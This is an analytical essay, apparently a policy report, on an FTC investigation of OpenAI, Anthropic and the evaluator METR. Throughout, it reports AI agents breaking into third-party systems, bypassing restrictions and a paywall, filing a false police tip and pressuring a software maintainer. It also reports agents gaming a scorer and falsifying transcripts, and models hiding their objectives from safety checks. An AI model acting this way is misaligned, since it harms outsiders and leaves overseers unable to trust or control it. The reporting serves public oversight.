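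Anthropic has some reason to feel singled out. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Trump also attacked Amodei on Truth Social that month, calling him a "perfect little angel".

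None of this shows that the FTC's investigation is retaliation, and Anthropic does not appear to have claimed that it is. The FTC sent OpenAI a demand of similar length on the same day, and Anthropic's models did break into other organisations' systems. The political warnings may also be older than the news of the investigation. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) described a similar passage in the prospectus on October 2, only two days after the investigation became public. Anthropic probably wrote that passage with the Pentagon in mind.

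### The warnings in the share offering

Ferguson accuses AI companies of frightening the public to win favourable regulation. A company doing this would have reason to sound calmer when addressing potential investors, so the S-1 is a rough test of his accusation.

Anthropic included the warnings in its IPO filing. The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when that company went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe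 caused by AI.

However, this is weak evidence of sincerity. An investor cannot easily sue over a danger that the company described before the sale, so lawyers list every danger they can think of in the risk section. Investors know this and discount what they read there. Anthropic could therefore repeat its warnings with little risk of putting off investors, whether or not its executives believed them.

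Commentators also disagree about whether Anthropic toned down the danger in its S-1. Nolan thought the filing's risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", complaining that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated misaligned models as an ordinary technical problem. Nolan was comparing the S-1 with what other companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz seems to have been comparing it with the danger as he sees it. Amodei himself has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Mowshowitz is right about the S-1, an FTC lawyer could compare it with Amodei's essays and ask which reflects what the company really thinks.

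Ferguson might also find Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1 useful. Mowshowitz read the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan and claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei was proposing a law to stop that process from running at full speed. These positions are compatible, since a company can want a limit that binds everyone and still race until one exists. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

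### OpenAI's pause and halted release

OpenAI took its most visible safety measures before the investigation became public on September 30. On September 20, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On September 28, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over poor safety results, though the Associated Press described this as a delay. OpenAI resumed training and evaluating its most capable models on October 1.

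These steps do not appear to be concessions to the FTC. The agency had opened its investigation in the summer, so OpenAI could have learned of it privately, but there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI's stated reasons are also enough to explain the steps. It had announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as early as August 18, four weeks after the Hugging Face incident became public.

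In November OpenAI explained its new precautions in a paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

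These commitments are more specific than the statement to Axios, which makes them more useful to the public but riskier for OpenAI. If the system actually took ten minutes to stop a job, the FTC could call the published figure misleading, though few ChatGPT users are likely to have read the paper.

### Anthropic's incident reports

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

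The S-1 gives more detail about what appear to be the same incidents. Almazora describes the failures as previously undisclosed, but their number and cause match the September report, so Anthropic may only have added details. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of a third party's system, gathered more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

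The exposure of one person's data is closer to a consumer injury than most of what the company has described. By itself, it would probably not be substantial enough for an unfairness case, but the FTC would want to know whether the incident records contain similar exposures.

In another report on October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report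 it "unacceptable".

The federal government responded within days and judged Anthropic much more harshly than the company had judged itself. Curi writes that the Super Intelligence Force's reporting mandate was a response to the company's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Fraud ordinarily requires an intention to deceive, and Anthropic had not reported that any employee had one. Ferguson might find this too lenient, because he argued in Austin that an agent is only a tool, which would make whatever Claude sent to a government website Anthropic's act. Anthropic would then be responsible for a false submission, but that would not show that anyone there meant to mislead the government, so "careless" would be a better word on the public evidence.

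Anthropic continued to publish unflattering material about its models. In October it assessed a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted, but Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". On October 25, eleven days after the FTC sent its demand, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall and collected aggregate voter counts for the state of Georgia without human authorisation. The incident was minor because the counts were publicly available.

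Like OpenAI, Anthropic held back some of its work. The company, which was about to sell shares, told investors that it had waited more than a month to begin pre-training its next frontier base model (pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data). It used the time to strengthen its protections against theft of its models and intellectual property. According to Almazora, Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier environments that it uses for reinforcement learning. It warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

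### Why companies under investigation say little

Lawyers usually advise a company under investigation to say as little as possible. US rules of evidence allow a company's own statements to be used against it, and the FTC can compare what a spokesperson says with internal documents and later sworn testimony. A mistaken denial could be worse than the original problem, because it might count as a new deceptive statement. A company also gains little by arguing in public with FTC staff, who can narrow the agency's demand.

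Anthropic had another reason for caution. Securities rules restrict what a company can say outside its prospectus while it prepares to sell shares, since regulators may treat promotional statements as an improper offer. But these rules can't fully explain its caution, because the company still discussed the dangers of AI publicly while leaving the FTC investigation to its lawyers. Amodei published long essays about AI policy in both September and November.

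That separation is hard to maintain when the investigation concerns the same dangers. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and broken into a stranger's computer. If it publishes a report, potential plaintiffs learn about the break-in, and the developer can no longer claim that it didn't know its agents might do this. If it keeps quiet and another agent does the same later, the victims can argue that it failed to warn them. Anthropic told investors that it could face claims of failure to warn, negligence and product liability. Silence can also be deceptive under Section 5 if it leaves consumers with a false idea of how safe a product is.

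Disclosing an incident is riskier for a company in the short run than concealing it, because the legal consequences come almost immediately rather than only if somebody finds out. An executive who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore be tempted to say nothing, unless the authorities treat concealment much more severely than disclosure.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself, and a law group sued over it in September, accusing the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice", Walker reports. Florida's attorney general also cited Axios' report on tens of thousands of potential incidents when seeking an injunction. The FTC would not have to prove knowledge to establish that a practice was unfair. But if it later sought refunds for consumers, a company's earlier warnings about its own agents could help show what the company knew.

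Publishing incident reports probably matters less to the FTC than to private plaintiffs. The agency has already demanded the companies' records of security incidents, presumably including ones they never announced. A private plaintiff usually has to set out a plausible case before a court will order a company to hand over its documents, so a published incident report may make the lawsuit possible. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have little to gain from hiding an incident from the FTC, but keeping it from the public could still help them avoid private lawsuits.

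Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives companies some protection when they fix a problem, because it generally prevents a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access should therefore not by itself count as an admission that it was at fault in July. But if OpenAI argued that stricter containment had not been feasible at the time, its opponent could point to the measures described in November. The rule also protects a company's fixes more reliably than its own investigation of what went wrong, which courts have often admitted as evidence. And if the FTC brought its case before one of its own administrative judges, looser rules of evidence would apply.

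The Super Intelligence Force's mandate could ease the problem if it turns out to be binding. A company that has to report an incident could not lawfully hide it, and would no longer look worse than competitors that kept quiet. The public might still learn less than it does now, because reports to the government need not be published.

Both companies have continued to publish since the October demands, Anthropic with its Georgia disclosure and OpenAI with its November paper, but outsiders cannot count the incidents that either company keeps to itself. Neither Walker nor Curi reports OpenAI or Anthropic saying whether the investigation will change what they disclose. Anthropic came closest in its S-1, where, according to Stanciuc, it told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy and expected to keep doing so. That statement was about advocacy, and a company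 can keep campaigning for AI safety while publishing less about its own failures.

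## METR and the inclusion of an outside evaluator

METR has seen internal records that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published, which is probably why the FTC wants to hear from it. Early coverage obscured this likely reason by listing METR with the companies under investigation. METR does not appear to have commented.

### What METR does

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents could do on a computer. It now also studies whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and stop that behavior. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments.

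Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this works in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days the investigators spent on OpenAI's premises in July and August. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote down as it worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another.

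OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found they could leave messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 of them used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin's figure of more than 1,000 attackers may count everyone on the board. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

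OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could cover and publish. It chose the dates under review, and the investigation left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw agent reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

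### Funding and access

METR gets most of its money from donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to mid-August 2026.

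METR has taken no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of their computing for free. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits. METR's *Why donate?* says the group also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it would accept such donations within limits, and conceded that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

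For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed nonpublic evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR published. METR also spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and three weeks attacking OpenAI's, and found new vulnerabilities in both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results.

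### Why the FTC might want METR's files

The private reports are probably the most valuable part of this material. If METR told a company in March that its monitoring had gaps, and the company advertised the same monitoring as robust in June, the report would help the FTC show what the company knew, which matters in a deception case. An evaluator's view of which cheap precautions would have contained the agents could also help in an unfairness case, where the FTC has to weigh harm against benefits.

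The companies also have copies of these reports, and the FTC has already demanded their records on incidents and safeguards. METR's copies would let the agency check whether the companies had handed over everything. Only METR is likely to have its own notes and records of its internal discussions about what to leave out. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal had already written to Sam Altman on September 9, asking among other things about OpenAI's restrictions on independent investigators.

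METR protects the information that developers give it. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal code names for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating such a model may see its output. These rules are designed to stop leaks and hackers. They would not allow METR to refuse a legal demand, because a private promise of confidentiality generally does not excuse the recipient of a demand from complying.

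### Target or witness

The headlines merged the claim that the FTC suspects METR of breaking the law with the claim that METR has evidence about companies the FTC suspects. Capelouto and Gold made the first claim in Semafor when they listed "a prominent safety watchdog" alongside the AI labs under investigation for the dangers of "their technology". This is an odd description of METR, which tests other organisations' models and sells nothing to consumers.

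The Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg and the CBS News report covered only who would receive demands, though both counted METR among the companies. Constantin's introduction then recast the CBS report as describing a probe that "covers labs including METR". Reporters seem to have read a list of planned recipients as a list of suspects.

Axios drew a clearer distinction two weeks later, when Curi's source put "third party AI organizations" in a later round of demands than OpenAI and Anthropic. The source did not name METR, but the description fits it well. The description also suggests that the agency sees such groups as separate from the companies whose conduct it is examining.

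The evidence therefore suggests that METR is a witness, though the FTC has not publicly ruled out that it is a target. A witness can also become a target if the FTC finds something unexpected in the witness's files.

### How far the FTC Act reaches a nonprofit

The FTC would have trouble suing METR, which is a nonprofit. Section 5 allows the agency to act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and section 44 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code limits corporations to bodies "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members". Courts have read these provisions as excluding genuine nonprofits from the FTC's jurisdiction.

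Nonprofit status alone does not put an organization outside the FTC's jurisdiction, however. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the agency had jurisdiction over a nonprofit dental association because it gave substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members. The FTC has also sued sham charities whose insiders kept the donations. METR resembles neither, since it publishes its research for anyone to read and the AI companies are not its members. To bring a case, the FTC would probably have to show that METR actually operated as a business, and no public evidence suggests that it did.

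Section 57b-1 lets the FTC send a civil investigative demand to any "person", which it defines to include an association "or other legal entity", with no exception for nonprofits. The demand can concern a suspected violation by someone else, and the FTC can sue both OpenAI and Anthropic. Similarly, the FTC cannot sue a bank under Section 5, but it can demand the bank's records on a customer it suspects of fraud.

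METR could still object that a demand was too broad or burdensome. Its website lists just over thirty technical and operations staff, so a 50-page demand like the ones the companies received would occupy a much larger share of its staff than of OpenAI's.

### METR's silence

The Reuters story of September 30 does not mention any reply from METR. That same day, METR's president, Chris Painter, was testifying to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He prepared this written testimony for the hearing, not as a response to the FTC. It would still be a little awkward for METR to now argue that the government should not have such information, though it could reasonably distinguish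 volunteering its findings from surrendering files that companies gave it in confidence.

METR published four updates between October 6 and November 5, on AI systems hiding their misbehaviour, OpenAI's internal monitoring and two parts of an Anthropic risk report. None of the titles mentions the FTC. METR's confidentiality rules may partly explain this. METR tells staff to base any comments about developers on public information, and warns them that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information.

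No report has shown that a demand reached METR by early December. It is unclear whether the demands for testimony that Curi reported in late October went to anyone at METR, because the FTC's spokesperson mentioned unnamed individuals at "other AI companies". METR is not a company, but some reporters had called it one.

### Whether developers will share less

The most serious argument against sending METR a demand is that developers would show it less. Nobody prominent appears to have made this argument publicly, but METR had a similar worry before the FTC's plan became known. Wijk and colleagues wrote in August that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions.

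A developer whose agents have just escaped from a test can bring in METR or ask its law firm to hire a security consultant. The lawyers can often claim legal privilege over the consultant's report, though courts sometimes reject the claim. An independent report from METR would have no such protection. If the FTC starts collecting METR's files, developers will have more reason to choose the consultant, whose findings may never become public.

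A federal appeals court took this kind of worry seriously in *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998). Microsoft, defending itself against the government's antitrust case, wanted two professors' notes and recordings of interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. The court refused, partly because companies would be less willing to talk to scholars who could not keep their confidences. METR could make a similar argument, but it would be harder to win against the FTC, which would be acting for the public, than against a private litigant. METR may also have direct evidence of the conduct under investigation, whereas the professors were studying business strategy.

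The extra legal risk to developers may also be smaller than they fear, since the FTC can demand most of the same records from them directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly promised to give evaluators access, and would have to explain why if they withdrew it. METR's work with them has continued to appear since September, although the companies had probably agreed to much of it before the investigation became public.

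METR's admission about its drafting also gives the FTC good reason to ask for earlier drafts, because evaluators may sometimes soften their wording to keep developers cooperative.

Before the investigation became public, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, complained that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR. The FTC can compel both, but Arnold and Llerena imagined METR helping investigators rather than answering their demands. Their proposal suggests a way to reduce the chilling effect. If the law guaranteed evaluators access, as Amodei proposed in November, developers could not respond to an FTC demand by shutting evaluators out.

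Until then, the FTC could limit the damage by getting what information it can from the companies and asking METR only for what is missing. The sequence Axios described, with companies first and third parties later, would allow this.

### Suspicion of METR's ties to Anthropic

METR also has critics who would probably welcome scrutiny of it. On September 14, two weeks before the disclosure, Bass (2026) alleged on X that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success, writing that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll." He argued that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and funds much of the network of organisations around METR.

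The payroll claim contradicts METR's account of its funding, and Bass's post cites no payment from Anthropic to METR. METR's published list of supporters does not include Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose donors METR does not name.

Other links between METR and Anthropic are better documented. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Some of METR's money may therefore come from people who have made money from Anthropic. This doesn't show that they influence METR's findings, and METR has published unfavorable findings about Anthropic's monitoring.

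The free computing and access that the companies give METR are a more direct reason for concern, because the companies can withdraw them. METR would also gain influence if Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies became law. If the FTC were trying to prove that the companies' safety warnings were a scheme to win favourable rules, it might therefore want METR's correspondence with them about policy, but there is no public sign that it has asked for any.

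### The Media Matters comparison

METR does not appear to have described the planned demand as retaliation for its speech. If it did, the obvious comparison would be Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors conservative media. In 2023 Media Matters reported that major brands' advertisements appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. In May 2025 the FTC, already under Ferguson, sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally coordinated boycotts.

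Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to go to court. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked the demand, finding that the group was likely to prove First Amendment retaliation. In October an appeals court declined to suspend that order while the FTC appealed. The case shows that a recipient can sometimes get an early ruling from an outside judge if it has a plausible claim that the agency is punishing it for what it published.

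On the present evidence, METR would have a weaker claim than Media Matters did. The judge in that case relied partly on hostile public remarks that senior FTC staff had made about Media Matters, and no comparable remarks about METR are known. The FTC also has an ordinary reason to approach METR, whose researchers spent six days inside OpenAI examining one of the incidents that made the investigation urgent. METR would find it hard to portray a demand limited to that work as punishment, but it could more easily challenge a demand for the names of its donors or its communications with journalists.

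## Safety researchers and former industry insiders

Few people who work on AI safety have said anything publicly about the FTC's investigation. The clearest reaction came from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, who responded on X with "Hell. Yes." Other researchers and former employees of AI companies gave many warnings in 2026, but these were about AI in general and often came before anyone outside the agency knew of the investigation.

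### Krueger's approval

Krueger works on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. He was a research director on the founding team of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. He had the idea for the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in 2023.

He doesn't appear to have explained his two-word post. He may have been pleased that an agency could force the companies to hand over their records, or simply that something was getting in their way, in which case he would welcome the investigation even if it found nothing. The post shows that one well-known researcher approved, but not how many of his colleagues agree.

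### Safety organisations and the news coverage

The reports by Associated Press, ABC News and Walker on September 30 quoted no safety researcher or former employee. Associated Press mentioned fears about what powerful AI could do to humanity, a few lines after describing an investigation of dangers to consumers. CBS News also gave experts' warnings as background. The senior official quoted by BNN Bloomberg described the aim as uncovering potential dangers to consumers, but a reader could easily conclude from the coverage that the FTC was investigating catastrophic risk.

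The Center for AI Safety published three issues of its *AI Safety Newsletter* between October 27 and November 24, the first of them a day after the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify. The issues' headlines in the newsletter's archive cover cyberattacks, the midterm elections, lawsuits over loss of control and Anthropic's share offering, but not the FTC. Headlines are only a rough guide to what the editors thought important, and the issues may well mention the investigation further down. According to one headline, safety advocates were clashing over strategy, so a common position on the FTC might have been hard to reach anyway.

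### Warnings from former employees

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned as an engineer at Anthropic three weeks before the disclosure, so he could not have been responding to news of the investigation. He criticised the whole industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A few days later, Amodei gave much the same reason for wanting a slower pace.

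Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, was one of two others who had left in February. He wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and blamed a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. The letter is too general to help an investigator much. ArcaMax included the warning in a story about Anthropic's decision that month to change its safety policy, and reported that Sharma had not immediately responded to a question about the change.

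Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reports that she announced her resignation in a New York Times guest essay that compared OpenAI's mistakes with Facebook's. She objected to the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands.

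Hitzig's warning is the least apocalyptic of the three and probably the most useful to the FTC, which has a long record on privacy. In 2019 the agency fined Facebook $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. In October it demanded marketing materials and privacy policies from OpenAI, where an investigator would look for promises about how the company uses private conversations.

These resignations also count against Ferguson's theory that the warnings are a sales tactic. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to sell shares, and public criticism was more likely to lower than raise the value of any stock Coxon still held. The moat argument does little to explain why people keep giving the same warnings after they leave these companies, though they could be sincere and still be wrong about AI.

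### What compulsory evidence could add

The best reason for a safety researcher to welcome the investigation is that the FTC can demand records that the companies have never volunteered. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely largely on what the companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, grades AI companies using public information and their survey answers. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of the company's broad set of tests and its work with outside testers.

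The institute published those grades in early July. OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May, and the company disclosed the break-in two weeks after the grades came out. The reviewers had no way to see what was going on inside OpenAI, and a company can be good at assessing risks but bad at containing its own tests, so the reviewers weren't necessarily careless.

Better evidence, such as internal records of what a company did, would not settle every argument about what it should have done on safety. Mistral, a French developer that came last in the index, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

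The FTC may also be investigating the wrong companies. It has not publicly named Mistral, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or Elon Musk's xAI, the three companies with failing grades. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention partly because they disclosed their own incidents. If investigators concentrate on these two, they will learn the most about companies that outsiders already know fairly well.

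Compulsory testimony might be even more valuable than documents, because some former employees have signed agreements not to criticise their employers. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after a public outcry. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays an allegation that Anthropic also put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after people criticised OpenAI. A co-founder had described the agreements as ambiguous, but former employees say they were explicit. This account comes from Anthropic's critics and concerns past practice.

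The FTC could still ask a former employee who had signed such an agreement to testify about what she told her managers about a risk and what they did about it. But it would have to know to ask, and nothing made public about the October demands mentions the companies' own estimates of catastrophic risk.

### Whether consumer law can address a catastrophe

Safety researchers judge an accident largely by what it suggests about future accidents. The Future of Life Institute told its subscribers about the Hugging Face break-in under the headline *The most urgent warning shot yet*. But the incident looks minor by the FTC's usual standards, because it did little economic damage and its direct victim was a company.

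The FTC also describes its work in terms that don't fit catastrophic risks such as human extinction. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026), the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection said the Commission's role is to make markets work through competition, consumer choice and innovation.

A catastrophe would easily meet most of the unfairness test, because the injury would be substantial, ordinary people could not avoid it, and it is hard to think of benefits that would outweigh it. But before a catastrophe happens, the FTC has to show that a company's conduct is *likely* to cause one.

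In 2016 the Commission ruled that LabMD, a medical testing company, had failed to protect patients' data. It held that a practice can be "likely" to cause injury when the possible harm is large, even if the probability is low. When a federal appeals court suspended the Commission's order later that year, it did not think "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. The court threw out the order in 2018 for a different reason, without settling the point.

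Suppose one practice is certain to cost a million people $10 each, while another has a 1% chance of costing 100 million people $1,000 each. The expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is $10 million for the first and $1 billion for the second. The Commission could act against both under its own reading, but only against the first under the court's, even though the second has an expected loss a hundred times larger. Most arguments about catastrophic AI risk resemble the second case, since even people who think a disaster quite possible seldom claim that a particular company's conduct will probably cause one.

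This limits the charges the FTC can bring against a company more than it limits what the agency can investigate. The agency could also act against ordinary failures that might lead to something worse. An agent that escapes from a test and exposes people's files causes a familiar kind of injury, and an order to prevent that would also make a more serious escape less likely.

FTC orders about data security often last 20 years and require an independent assessment every two years. A similar order against an AI developer would give outside assessors access that the company could not revoke, which is stronger than the access Amodei and Altman promised voluntarily. But the order would have to specify what the company must do. An appeals court struck down the FTC's order against LabMD because it required reasonable security without saying what that involved, and an order to keep AI agents "reasonably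 contained" could fail in the same way.

Private lawyers are trying to stretch business law in a similar direction. The public interest group that sued OpenAI on September 29 complained of a practice that "threatens serious harm on the public", Walker reports. The public includes far more people than OpenAI's customers. A ruling in the group's favour would help the FTC's argument but would not be binding.

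Some catastrophes would remain largely beyond the reach of consumer protection law. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper that Krueger co-wrote, describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI escaping or attacking anyone. Companies, governments and individuals would keep replacing human workers and decision-makers with AI because each replacement seemed worthwhile, until human preferences no longer had much influence. There might be no deception at any stage and no single sale that injured the buyer.

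A law written for the purpose would avoid many of these difficulties. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, covers the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would adopt transparency rules similar to California's and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls it the most serious AI safety bill so far. Safety advocates were divided over whether it went far enough.

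Transformer's *A deal not worth making* recounts how safety advocates argued in 2025 about whether to accept a federal ban on state AI laws as part of a deal. The FTC's investigation requires no such deal because it relies on a law that Congress passed long ago. For advocates who doubt that Congress will act soon, this is a fairly strong argument for supporting the investigation despite its narrow scope.

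### Whether the public would see the evidence

Researchers outside the government would gain little from these records if the FTC kept them confidential. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported on an earlier investigation in July 2023, into whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws by scraping public data and publishing false information. The public learned the details because The Washington Post obtained the FTC's 20-page demand. The agency does not appear to have announced a result in the three years since.

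The FTC can also gather information for a study instead of a case, as it did in September 2025 when it sent orders to several companies about chatbots and children. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) noted that the orders would give the agency nonpublic information about how the companies viewed children's safety. Such studies sometimes end in a public report, but Ferguson has been wary of reports that discuss the future. When FTC staff published a report on AI partnerships in January 2025, he and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, objected to its closing section. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, they thought the agency should not have published speculation about AI's future, and advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism."

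Evidence about catastrophic risk is almost entirely about the future. Ferguson might agree to publish an account of what OpenAI's agents did in July, but he seems much less likely to publish the company's researchers' forecasts of what the agents will be able to do in 2028. Safety researchers would probably learn more from those forecasts.

The public would learn more if the FTC brought charges than if it produced a study. The agency normally publishes its complaint when it sues, and when it settles, it also publishes the proposed order and invites comments for 30 days. If it closes the investigation without acting, most of the evidence will probably stay private, so safety researchers have a reason to hope it finds a violation, even a fairly ordinary one.

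### Whether the investigation could discourage warnings

Ferguson's suspicion of safety warnings could discourage the people who give them, many of whom still work at the companies. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July request for tools to slow AI down by the time the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter about the break-in. If the FTC set out to prove that such warnings were a marketing strategy, it would want the messages in which employees discussed the risks among themselves. Researchers who expect government lawyers to read their messages may stop writing down half-formed worries, which are often how a company first learns of a problem. No safety researcher appears to have made this argument publicly about the FTC.

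A dispute in 2025 gives some idea of how legal demands can affect critics. Transformer reported that OpenAI, during its litigation with Musk, subpoenaed more of its nonprofit critics than people had first realised. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of these groups, the Midas Project, said the subpoena made it very hard for his organisation to get insurance. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI sought its critics' documents, while the FTC mainly wants the companies' own. It would be closer if the FTC started demanding independent researchers' or METR's correspondence about policy.

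An investigation can also make it easier to speak up. An engineer who has seen something alarming now knows that a federal agency is interested, and a company under investigation would be foolish to punish her for talking to the agency. If the FTC argues that a company told customers its agents were safer than its staff believed, her earlier warning becomes valuable evidence and she looks right. The same warning becomes evidence of a scheme if the FTC argues that the company exaggerated the danger. The October demands seem closer to a case about overstated safety, so the worry that warnings will be used this way is probably less pressing than Ferguson's speeches suggest.

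### The November 18 statement

Seven weeks after the disclosure, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the Center's *AISN #86* (2026).

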